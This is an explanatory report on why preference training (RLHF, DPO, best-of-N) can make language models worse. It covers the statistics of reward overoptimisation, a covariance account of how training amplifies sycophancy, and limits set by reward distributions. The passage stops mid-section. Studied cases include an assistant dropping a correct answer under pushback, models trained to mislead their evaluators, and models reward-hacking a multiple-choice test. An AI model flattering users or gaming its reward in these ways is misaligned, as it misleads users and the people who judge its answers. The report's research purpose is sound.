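# Why preference-trained language models can give worse answers, and how to find the cause

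## Preference training and two explanations for worse answers

Preference training adjusts a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers rely on it because helpfulness and tact are hard to define by rule, while a person comparing two answers can usually pick the better one. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), took its present form in 2017. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described it as the central method for fine-tuning the leading models of the time. AI judges as well as people now make the comparisons, and developers often add training in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang,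 Tian and colleagues, 2026) finds the same weakness in all of these methods, since each optimises a score that only stands in for the real goal.

Preference training usually improves answers at first. Past some point, more training can stop helping or make answers worse, even as the score it maximises keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. One explanation is that the judges favour agreement or a confident tone over accuracy, so the model learns to agree and sound confident. The other is that the statistics of the scores cause the problem, even if the judges are fair: there may be too few comparisons, a few answers may have extremely high scores, or the model's best answers may be hardly better than its average ones.

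### From comparisons to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a training pipeline with three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers to get the base policy π₀, which assigns a probability to every possible answer y to a prompt x. They then sample pairs of answers from π₀, ask evaluators to mark the better answer in each pair, and fit a reward model to those judgments. Finally, they train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

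Fitting the reward model requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that an evaluator prefers one answer depends only on its lead in score:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

An answer has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen if the two scores are equal, 73% if it leads by one point, and 95% if it leads by three. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer the evaluator chose and y_l is the one they rejected. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes nothing, and a reward of 2.3 means little by itself.

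In the third phase the policy π maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the base policy. KL divergence, or K, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the answers that the new policy produces; it is zero when the two policies agree. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among answers of the sort on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. For an unrestricted policy the solution has a closed form:

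π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the exponential tilt. A larger β means stronger optimisation pressure, and β = 0 returns the base policy. Practical training algorithms only approximate the formula, but it makes an important restriction visible. As *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes, the tilt reweights answers that the base policy already supports. An answer that π₀ would give once in a billion draws needs a lead in reward of about 21/β merely to draw level with a common one.

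Best-of-N applies the same pressure without any training. The system draws N answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. The usual figure for how far this moves the answer distribution is

K = log N − (N − 1)/N,

which gives 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Researchers long treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound, and a simple case shows how loose the bound can be. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, K can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. It is accurate when each single answer is so improbable that repeated draws rarely coincide, a condition that long answers meet more easily than one-word ones.

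Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Solving the tilt formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = (1/β) log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + (1/β) log Z(x). The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. Developers can then fit the policy straight to the comparisons by minimising the average of

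−log σ( (1/β) · [ log π(y_w | x)/π₀(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)/π₀(y_l | x) ] ).

(Rafailov and colleagues use β for the weight of the penalty, which this report writes as 1/β.) DPO still learns a reward, which is represented within the policy as the log-ratio of new to old probabilities. This reward can go wrong for the same reasons.

### Quality, approval and reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an exchange about which country produced the most rice in 2020. The assistant correctly answered China. The user objected without giving a reason, and the assistant apologised and changed its answer to India. After the objection, the assistant could have stood by China (reply A) or apologised and said India (reply B).

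Each reply has three scores. True quality, q, is how good the reply is by the developer's standard; if that standard is correctness, A scores 1 and B scores 0. Evaluator approval, h, is how an evaluator rates the reply during labelling, often in a few minutes and without looking anything up. An evaluator who is unsure about rice may well prefer the gracious apology. Learned reward, r, is the score the reward model gives after fitting a finite set of these judgements. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) call these three quantities oracle reward, human reward and proxy reward in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

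h can differ from q because evaluators like things other than quality, and r can differ from h because the reward model gets some things wrong about the evaluators. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) explicitly makes this distinction. Its experiments dealt with the mismatch between reward model and labels, and it lists the mismatch between labels and human intent as a separate source of overoptimisation that its set-up could not capture.

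A hypothetical example shows how preference training can make answers worse even when the reward model matches evaluators' preferences exactly. Suppose the base policy gives the correct reply, A, 80% of the time and a wrong reply, B, 20% of the time, but 60% of evaluators prefer B. The reward model then scores B higher than A by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Training multiplies the odds of B by 1.5 for every unit of β, which sets how strongly the policy favors higher-scoring replies. The trained model gives B 27% of the time at β = 1 and 65% of the time at β = 5, where correct replies have fallen from 80% to 35%.

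For the second gap, suppose 60% of evaluators correctly prefer A, but we collect only five comparisons. There is about a 32% chance that most of the five favour B anyway, in which case training pushes the model towards India. With 101 comparisons, the chance is about 2%. If 60% of evaluators had preferred B, increasing the comparisons from five to 101 would have raised the chance of a reward that favours India from 68% to 98%. Real reward models pool comparisons across thousands of prompts, so the result for one question seldom depends on only five labels. The arithmetic still applies to any kind of answer that appears in few comparisons.

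The gain from selection also depends on how much better the base policy's best answers are than its average ones. Even if r, h and q agreed perfectly, selection could only choose among answers that the base policy produces. If it already says China 99 times in 100, a perfect reward can raise accuracy by at most one percentage point. If all its proofs of a theorem contain the same mistake, picking the best of a thousand does not help.

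### Evaluator-pleasing and reward-distribution limits

Evaluator-pleasing is a loss of quality that occurs because evaluators systematically favour a feature other than quality, such as length, confidence or flattery, and training increases that feature. Sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied belief even when it is wrong, counts as evaluator-pleasing when evaluators' preferences cause it. The best-known example of sycophancy in a deployed product is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. A reward-distribution limit is a plateau or loss in quality that would occur even with unbiased evaluators, because of the spread of the reward scores, their upper tail, or the limited sample of comparisons used to produce them.

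Evaluator bias and errors from limited data can each occur without the other, and two theoretical papers from 2026 each isolate one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) assumes a reward model with infinite data, so evaluator bias is the only remaining problem, and still derives conditions under which training makes a model more sycophantic. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) takes labels from a fixed "gold" model that defines quality, so the evaluator cannot be biased. Even then, a limited number of comparisons can improve the model only so much, and optimising harder against the learned reward risks overoptimisation.

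Sycophantic behaviour alone does not show that a model has learned to please its evaluators. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found only a weak preference for agreeable answers in three large sets of human comparisons, and it was often strongest where the user was right. They point out that even when evaluators have good reasons to prefer agreeable answers, a model trained on their choices can learn a broader link between agreement and reward. In that case the evaluators judged well, but the reward model wrongly extended their preference to cases where the user was wrong.

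The definitions raise two counterfactual questions. Would the loss remain if the same evaluators gave unlimited labels under the same conditions? Would it remain if unbiased evaluators gave the same number of labels?

| | Loss would remain with unbiased evaluators | Loss would vanish with unbiased evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss would remain with unlimited labels** | Both causes, each sufficient alone; or a base policy whose answers differ too little in quality; or something else entirely | Evaluator-pleasing |
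| **Loss would vanish with unlimited labels** | Reward-distribution limit due to scarce comparisons | The two causes in combination |

"Unbiased" evaluators, in this sense, can still make mistakes, but the mistakes are independent and average out as labels accumulate. Mistakes that many evaluators share remain no matter how much data is collected. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) addresses this problem and proposes auditing how annotation conditions affect labels. The assumption of "unlimited labels" also requires a reward model flexible enough to fit them. A reward model that cannot represent the difference between a polite correction and a rude one will keep confusing them, however many comparisons it receives.

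The rice question can produce the case in the bottom right cell. Suppose 90% of evaluators would prefer the correct reply on accuracy alone, but their fondness for an apology lowers this to 52%. With unlimited labels, the reward would still slightly favour the correct answer, China. Five labels would mislead the reward model less than 1% of the time without the bias but 46% of the time with it, because the bias leaves a majority too small for five labels to detect reliably.

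### Why the common symptom fits both

What developers usually notice is that learned reward goes up while measured quality stays flat or drops. With all three quantities on a common scale, the reward splits into

r = q + (h − q) + (r − h).

Training favours answers for which the sum is large, and any of the three terms can make it large. If r rises while q stays flat, the two gaps together have grown, and measuring h again on answers from the trained model helps identify which one is responsible. If approval rises along with the reward, that points to the first gap; if approval stalls while the reward rises, that points to the second. Wen and colleagues measured this in models of about seven billion parameters, small by present standards, and found that approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed.

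The causes also reinforce each other. If the base policy's answers to a prompt are all about equally good, q contributes almost nothing to the differences in r, and even a slight preference for flattery among evaluators may account for most of the differences that training can select on. The same preference would do little harm on a prompt where the answers vary widely in quality. Shapira and colleagues also show that a few answers that agree with the user and have extremely high rewards can dominate under strong optimization pressure, even when answers that correct the user receive higher rewards on average.

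Both gaps are instances of Goodhart's law. In 1975, Charles Goodhart remarked about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), and the common wording is now "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) briefly explains. In the regressional kind, the measure is the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high measure also selects for error, as when a coach drafts basketball players on height alone. In the extremal kind, strong selection reaches values outside the range where the measure and goal were correlated. In the causal kind, someone raises a feature that is correlated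 with the goal but doesn't cause it. In the adversarial kind, an agent games the measure on purpose. Gao and colleagues proved that independent, normally distributed noise makes gains smaller than the reward predicts but never turns them into losses. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, the measure and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, according to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). Goodhart's law applies equally to a biased evaluator and a badly estimated reward, so it doesn't identify the cause.

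### Plateau, peak and net harm

"Worse answers" can refer to different patterns in how quality changes as optimisation pressure increases. On a plateau, quality rises and then levels off. Further training wastes effort but does no harm, and the model remains better than the base policy. In a fall from a peak, quality rises and then declines, as in the curves that Gao and colleagues measured in simulation. The final model may still beat the base policy, but stopping earlier would have produced a better one. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes this overoptimisation from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised model earns more reward even on new prompts, but the reward no longer matches what users want.

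If a trained model performs worse than its base policy, the developer would have done better to skip the training. This can happen after an initial improvement, or without one. In the example where 60% of evaluators prefer India, every increase in β lowers the share of correct replies, so no stopping point improves on the base policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a more formal account, modeling the reward as a weighted mix of true quality and a spurious feature that the preference data reward. Its appendix works through a two-answer example in which RLHF lowers the rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive in training. A model may also improve on average across all prompts but fall below its base policy on the minority in which the user holds a false belief. To detect this, developers need the base policy's results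 on those prompts, but many comparisons include only successive checkpoints of the trained model.

### Causes outside both explanations

Answers can also get worse after preference training for reasons unrelated to evaluators' tastes or the distribution of rewards. Updates that make a model better at conversation may make it forget a skill that the comparisons never exercised, such as translation into a rare language. Beirami and colleagues note that a small KL divergence from the base policy suggests that the model has largely kept its abilities, so forgetting becomes a more plausible explanation as the divergence grows. A model can also have picked up a trait before preference training began, by copying it from other models that wrote its training answers.

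Alternatively, the measure of quality may be at fault. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), models were trained on multiple-choice mathematics problems whose correct option was always A. A model could earn full reward by solving the problem or by choosing A every time. Many learned to choose A, and their accuracy fell towards chance once the options appeared in random order, though some larger models trained on the same reward stayed accurate. The models that learned to choose A would have scored highly on a test that kept the correct option at A. Their lower scores on the shuffled test could be misread as a loss of mathematical ability, when some of the drop may reflect a habit of choosing A whatever their reasoning had concluded.

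## The theory of how training amplifies what evaluators favour

The rice example had only two possible replies, so the difference in their rewards determined which way training pushed the model. A real model can endorse or correct a false belief in thousands of different wordings, each with its own reward. Shapira and colleagues derived a formula for what determines the direction in that case. It applies to sycophancy and to any other behaviour that can be measured as a number for each answer, such as the answer's length or how many apologies it contains.

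### The covariance formula

Call that number g(x, y). For sycophancy, g is 1 if answer y endorses the false belief in prompt x and 0 if it corrects it. The exponential tilt multiplies each base probability by e^(βr)/Z, so the average of g over the trained model's answers is

E_β[g] = E₀[g · e^(βr)] / Z, where Z = E₀[e^(βr)]

and E₀ means an average over the base policy's answers. To get the change, subtract the base average E₀[g], writing it as E₀[g] · Z / Z so that both terms have the same denominator:

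E_β[g] − E₀[g] = ( E₀[g · e^(βr)] − E₀[g] · E₀[e^(βr)] ) / Z.

The numerator is the definition of a covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. So

E_β[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀(g, e^(βr)) / Z.

Because Z is always positive, training increases a behaviour exactly when the base policy's answers that show it tend to have large weights e^(βr). The equation holds at every β and for any reward, however the developers obtained it.

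When g is either 0 or 1, the covariance becomes a comparison of two groups. Let p be the share of base answers that agree with the false belief, m₁ the average of e^(βr) over those answers, and m₀ its average over the corrections. Then

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀.

Suppose 30% of base answers agree, every agreeing answer scores 0.5 and every correction scores 0. At β = 2, an agreeing answer has weight e^(2 × 0.5) = 2.72 and a correction has weight 1, so Z = 1.52. Agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 / 1.52 = 0.24, from 30% to about 54%. Shapira and colleagues also use the ratio m₁/m₀ to derive a penalty that would hold agreement at its base rate.

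The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base policy is evenly split and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A base policy that strongly favours the correct answer is practically immune to the effect only when β is moderate, although Shapira and colleagues infer this immunity without that limit. If 1% of base answers agree, the same rewards raise the share to 2.7% at β = 2 but to 60% at β = 10, where m₁ is 148.

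For small β, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the formula reduces to

change in agreement ≈ β · p(1 − p) · (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of corrections).

The last bracket is the reward tilt. In the example, this approximation gives 31.05% agreement at β = 0.1, where the exact figure is 31.06%, and 51% at β = 2, where the exact figure is 54%. Over a set of prompts, the sign of the average of p(1 − p) times the tilt determines whether agreement rises or falls, so a strong tilt has little effect on prompts where the base policy almost never agrees. The theorem guarantees this direction for β up to some unspecified positive value.

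A lemma in the paper's appendix covers the later stages of training. At any value of β, a slight increase in β moves agreement in the direction of the tilt measured on the current model's answers. A developer who measures the tilt only once, on the base policy, may therefore predict the wrong direction later in training.

### Selection by rank

Best-of-N obeys a similar formula, with ranks in place of scores. Let U(y) be the share of base answers that score no higher than y. A draw wins if the other N − 1 draws all score below it, which happens with probability U^(N−1), and any of the N draws may be the winner. Selection therefore multiplies the base probability of each answer by N · U^(N−1), and

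change in E[g] = N · Cov₀(g, U^(N−1)).

This describes the sampling exactly, provided that no two draws tie.

In the example, every agreeing answer outranks every correction. Best-of-4 returns a correction only if all four draws are corrections, which has probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24, so agreement rises to 76%. (The formula wrongly gives 85% unless ties are first broken at random.) The exponential tilt reaches the same 76% at about β = 4, but unlike best-of-4, it depends on the size of the lead. If agreeing answers scored only 0.01 higher than corrections, instead of 0.5 higher, best-of-4 would still return one 76% of the time, while β = 4 would leave agreement at 31%.

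### How a few high scores reverse the direction

Now suppose corrections always score 0.2, while an agreeing answer scores 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. As before, 30% of base answers agree. Agreeing answers average 0.1, so the tilt is −0.1 and weak optimisation should reduce agreement. At β = 1, m₁ is 0.9 + 0.1e = 1.17 and m₀ is e^0.2 = 1.22, so agreement falls slightly, to 29%. At β = 3, m₁ is 2.91 and m₀ is only 1.82, so agreement rises to 41%. The agreeing answers that score 1 are only 3% of the base policy's answers, but at β = 3 they account for most of m₁.

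| Optimisation pressure | Agreement when agreeing answers score 0.5 and corrections 0 | Agreement when one agreeing answer in ten scores 1, the rest 0, and corrections 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| β = 1 | 41% | 29% |
| β = 3 | 66% | 41% |
| β = 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Best of 4 | 76% | 12% |
| Best of 16 | over 99% | 39% |
| Best of 100 | almost 100% | 95% |

The rate of agreement swings much more widely with best-of-N. Any correction, scoring 0.2, outranks the many agreeing answers that score 0, so agreement falls when there are only a few draws. With a hundred draws, one of the rare top-scoring agreeing answers is nearly always present and wins. A developer who saw agreement fall by more than half with best-of-4 would wrongly expect best-of-100 to lower it too. Shapira and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a few corrections score extremely highly, so weak optimisation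 raises agreement and strong optimisation lowers it.

The second example is evaluator-pleasing only if the score of 1 reflects what evaluators favour. They may strongly favour one agreeing answer in ten, perhaps because it gives a warm and plausible justification, or the score may be an estimation error. The covariance formula gives the same result either way.

The shape of the reward distribution also determines how much harm a given bias does. If every agreeing answer had scored 0.1, the tilt would still be −0.1, but agreement would fall at every β. With the uneven scores, agreement rises above its base rate at about β = 1.5. If a small evaluator bias adds 0.05 to the score of every agreeing answer, this happens at about β = 0.9, even though corrections still score higher on average.

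### From labels to reward tilt

Optimisation magnifies a tilt already in the reward. To trace the tilt to the labels, Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. If evaluators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the fitted model reproduces their choice probabilities exactly. The reward of one answer minus that of another then equals the log-odds log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that evaluators prefer the first answer to the second.

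Comparing two agreeing answers, or two corrections, reveals nothing about which group is better. That information comes from mixed pairs, which contain one of each. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds over such pairs:

B(x) = E[ log( P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁) ) ],

where y₁ is a random agreeing answer from the base policy and y₀ a random correction. Under these assumptions B is equal to the reward tilt. The lead of 0.5 in the first example corresponds to evaluators who choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, and at β = 2 that modest majority was enough to take agreement from 30% to 54%.

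B can be negative even when evaluators choose agreement more often than not, because log-odds have no lower bound. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 5% grovel so badly that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement then wins 57% of mixed comparisons. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the ordinary agreeing answers and −9.21 for the grovelling ones, and the weighted average is −0.08. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any majority short of unanimity.

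A negative tilt gives little protection in practice if it comes from a handful of terrible, grovelling answers, because optimisation soon eliminates them. In this example, agreement rises above its base rate of 30% at about β = 0.04 and reaches 38% at β = 1.

Sometimes no set of scores can fit the preferences. Evaluators may prefer answer b to d, d to c, and c to b, perhaps because a different feature stands out in each pair. An appendix to the paper constructs a four-answer case with such a cycle, in which B is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward tilts the other way, by −0.07. For preferences of this kind Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker result:

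reward tilt ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

Here ε is the average gap between the real and predicted choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and all these probabilities must lie between δ and 1 − δ. If that range is 10% to 90% and the average error is two percentage points, any B above 0.22 guarantees a positive tilt. That threshold corresponds to a uniform majority of about 56%. With an average error of five points, the threshold rises to 0.56, or a majority of about 64%, so the 62% majority in the first example no longer guarantees a positive tilt.

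### How far the assumptions hold

The assumption of unlimited data matters only for the step from labels to reward. The covariance formula also applies to a reward fitted to fifty labels, but that reward includes estimation error. Suppose this error adds normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5, to the scores of agreeing answers and none to those of corrections, as might happen if agreeing answers were rare in the data. The tilt stays the same on average, but at β = 2 the noise multiplies m₁ by 1.65.

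Exact optimisation is a stronger idealisation. The exponential tilt treats each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so a habit it learns on one kind of prompt can spread to others. Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction mainly with best-of-N, which avoids this problem. They sorted prompts by the sign of the tilt, measured on answers from a different model, and found that more selection raised agreement where the tilt was positive and lowered it where the tilt was negative. The algebra already guarantees that selection follows ranks, but the experiment adds evidence that an average tilt measured on one model's answers can predict whether selection raises or lowers agreement in another's. They obtained the two groups of answers by instructing a model to either support or correct the user, and they acknowledge that the reward models may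 have responded partly to the resulting difference in style.

The division into agreement and correction also leaves out answers that ignore the false claim or hedge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used seven categories, from strong challenge to explicit validation, with omission in between. The covariance formula can handle a graded measure of agreement, but the mixed-pair statistic needs two groups, and moving the omissions from one group to the other can change its sign. People also don't always classify answers the same way. In a pilot for *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators labelled 48 interactions as sycophantic, not sycophantic or indeterminate. Pairs of annotators gave the same label 86% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67.

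### Labelling by the prompt's own author

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why evaluators might favour an answer that endorses a false belief. They may find it kinder or more supportive, even if they know it is wrong, or they may hold the belief themselves. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since someone who has just asserted a falsehood may well take a correction for a mistake. The paper therefore conjectures, but doesn't test, that labelling by the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophantic rewards and policies than labelling by others.

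Some of the best-known evidence of evaluator bias comes from data labelled by the people who wrote the prompts. Sharma and colleagues looked for the bias in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the crowdworkers wrote a message to the model and then chose between two replies. Without a matching set of labels from people who didn't write the prompts, we can't tell whether writing them caused a bias found in this dataset.

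Figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues allow a rough comparison. They measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, as a share of comparisons. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers to their own questions. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, where annotators did not write all of the prompts.

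That ordering fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test it. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Community Alignment annotators chose among four answers, most of which a model had written to represent different values, and 66% of the comparisons were not in English. Its labelling is also not fully independent, because the annotators supplied some opening prompts and wrote every later turn. About 20 crowdworkers accounted for roughly 80% of the HH-RLHF data, so their habits could have shaped the result.

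Results from the two author-labelled datasets also differ on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, where the conjecture should work best. The preference for agreeable answers was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but 3.4 in HH-RLHF. Paid crowdworkers, whom Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe as playing the part of a user, may type claims they don't believe, which would make them less likely to share the errors in their own prompts. A direct test would have prompt authors and strangers label the same answers.

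Even a positive result wouldn't mean that independent labelling fully solves the problem. Independent labellers can still hold common misconceptions or prefer a gentle answer for its tone. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes another source of bias, the annotator's own state while labelling. The same mechanism would amplify this bias regardless of who wrote the prompt.

### Rival accounts

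Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that pairwise preferences are inherently flawed because asking which answer is better combines accuracy, tone, brevity and other qualities into one choice, although their relative importance changes with the situation. Agreement with the user tends to correlate with perceived quality, so the preferences still favour it, and Cheng argues that no amount of data can remove this bias. By contrast, Cheng claims, evaluators can check each error separately, and every new prohibition narrows the range of permitted answers. Cheng therefore proposes asking evaluators what is wrong with an answer, but accepts that helpfulness and tone may still require positive preferences. The paper reports no new experiments and relies on earlier ones, including a study in which penalising wrong reasoning, without rewarding correct reasoning, matched standard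 reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

Comparisons need not lead to sycophancy. B can be negative, and the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured correction on most prompts. The mathematics result may be due more to the answers being checkable than to the negative feedback. If an evaluator who believes that India produced the most rice is asked what is wrong with the reply "China", they will report a factual error. Written prohibitions can also be biased. In an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a language model wrote grading rules for AI judges, and its rule for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

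*Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) attributes the problem to the use of a single reward. Evaluators dislike both errors and social discomfort, and both lower the same score, so a blunt correction can reduce it as much as a false statement. This explanation is compatible with the covariance formula and offers a reason why B might be positive.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether annotators have real preferences to report. If annotators without real preferences chose at random, every P would be one half, B would be zero, and there would be no bias to amplify. But they may instead rely on a cue such as a friendly tone, and a reward model can learn that pattern. The theory of Shapira and colleagues requires only that the frequencies of choice be stable, whatever causes them. If those frequencies change with the instructions,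 a value of B measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) raises a different challenge, arguing that sycophancy is mostly in place before preference training starts. The covariance formula is consistent with this, since it takes the base rate p as given and predicts only the change. The paper's analysis of the training data is harder to reconcile with a simple account in which biased labels increase sycophancy. The researchers identified a direction in each model's internal activations that corresponds to agreeing with the user. In all three model families, the answers evaluators chose scored higher along this direction, on average, than the answers they rejected. Yet preference training raised measured sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. This may be because the average covers the whole dataset,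 including prompts without any false belief, while the formula depends on the tilt where the user is wrong.

The theory also struggles to explain behaviour that the starting model rarely shows. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that pretrained models already defer to a claim in the prompt, but mostly keep their own answer when the user merely objects. Every later checkpoint tested gave up its answer more often. Moderate reweighting of the pretrained model's own answers would produce little of this behaviour, because p(1 − p) is so small. The behaviour could have come from the earlier fine-tuning on example answers, which can teach responses that the pretrained model rarely gives.

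## The theory of how reward distributions limit improvement

Improvement can stall even when the evaluators have no bias for training to amplify. The cause may be too few comparisons, a few extreme scores, or a reward model that either confuses the best answers with merely good ones or gives nearly every answer the same score. Whether a stall can turn into real harm depends largely on whether the errors in the reward are related to answer quality.

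### Spread and data

Aouad and colleagues derived a ceiling on how much M comparisons can improve a model's answers. They assume that the quality of every possible answer comes independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ (this σ is a spread, not the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula). Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, whatever its quality, so p reflects how often an answer from the comparisons is also a candidate reply to a new prompt. The developers choose which pairs to compare without knowing anything about quality. The base policy picks blindly among the relevant answers, so its average quality is μ. Whatever a trained policy does with the data, its average gain over the base policy satisfies

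gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K follows from the objective that preference training maximises. For any function f of the answer, the largest possible value of E_π[f] − KL(π ‖ π₀) is log E₀[e^f], which the exponential tilt attains. A policy at divergence K therefore cannot have an E_π[f] above K + log E₀[e^f]. Let f = t(q − μ) for some positive number t. Quality is normal under the base policy, so log E₀[e^f] = t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

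gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For the part with M, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. Let Z be the lead over μ of the best compared answer that is relevant to the prompt, or zero if none exceeds μ. The gain cannot be larger than the average of Z. On average at most 2pM of the compared answers are relevant, and each adds at most e^(t²σ²/2) to the average of e^(tZ), which is therefore no larger than (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms (Jensen's inequality allows this step) gives

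gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice of t turns this into σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Neither half of the proof requires the labels to be correct, so the ceiling also holds when evaluators make random mistakes.

With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and best-of-1,000, K is about 5.9. For 600 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is log 13, or 2.6. This is less than K, so the amount of data determines the ceiling, which is about 2.3 standard deviations. For 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 8.7, so K determines the ceiling, which is about 3.4. Beyond roughly 18,400 comparisons, more data cannot raise the ceiling for best-of-1,000. Even a perfect reward would gain no more than 3.2 standard deviations on average, because that is how far above the mean the best of a thousand draws from a normal distribution falls on average.

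Collecting more comparisons raises the ceiling very slowly. Doubling it from 2.3 would take about 1.4 million comparisons instead of 600, and about 78,000 draws per prompt to make use of them. The ceiling is also proportional to σ, so it is low whenever the base policy's answers are all about equally good.

This bound stops rising once K passes log(1 + 2pM), however hard the developers optimise, so it implies a plateau rather than a decline. A badly fitted reward can still make answers worse. But Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes close to the bound, in which each answer's reward is its expected quality given the data. Average reward then equals average quality, so harder optimisation can't lower quality. They recommend keeping K near log(pM) partly to avoid overoptimisation, but that danger comes from how the reward was fitted, not from the bound.

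The assumption of independent qualities is unrealistic because it means that a comparison gives no information about similar answers. Real reward models generalise, and p accounts for this only crudely. Even so, the best gain in the simulations by Aouad and colleagues grew roughly as √(log M).

### Heavy and light tails

The reward can be written as r = q + ε, where q is the answer's quality and ε is the error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the size of the regressional Goodhart effect, or "winner's curse", in best-of-N when quality and error are normally distributed. The winner's score overstates its quality by √(V(1 − λ)) · m_N, where V is the variance of the error, λ is the share of the score's variance that comes from quality, and m_N is the average maximum of N standard normal draws. If quality and error both have variance 1, the winner of best-of-1,000 scores 4.6 above the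 average answer, and half of that lead comes from error.

Both halves keep growing as N increases if the errors are normal, but with other error distributions the growth can come entirely from luck. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t, as it does under a power law such as 1/x³. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

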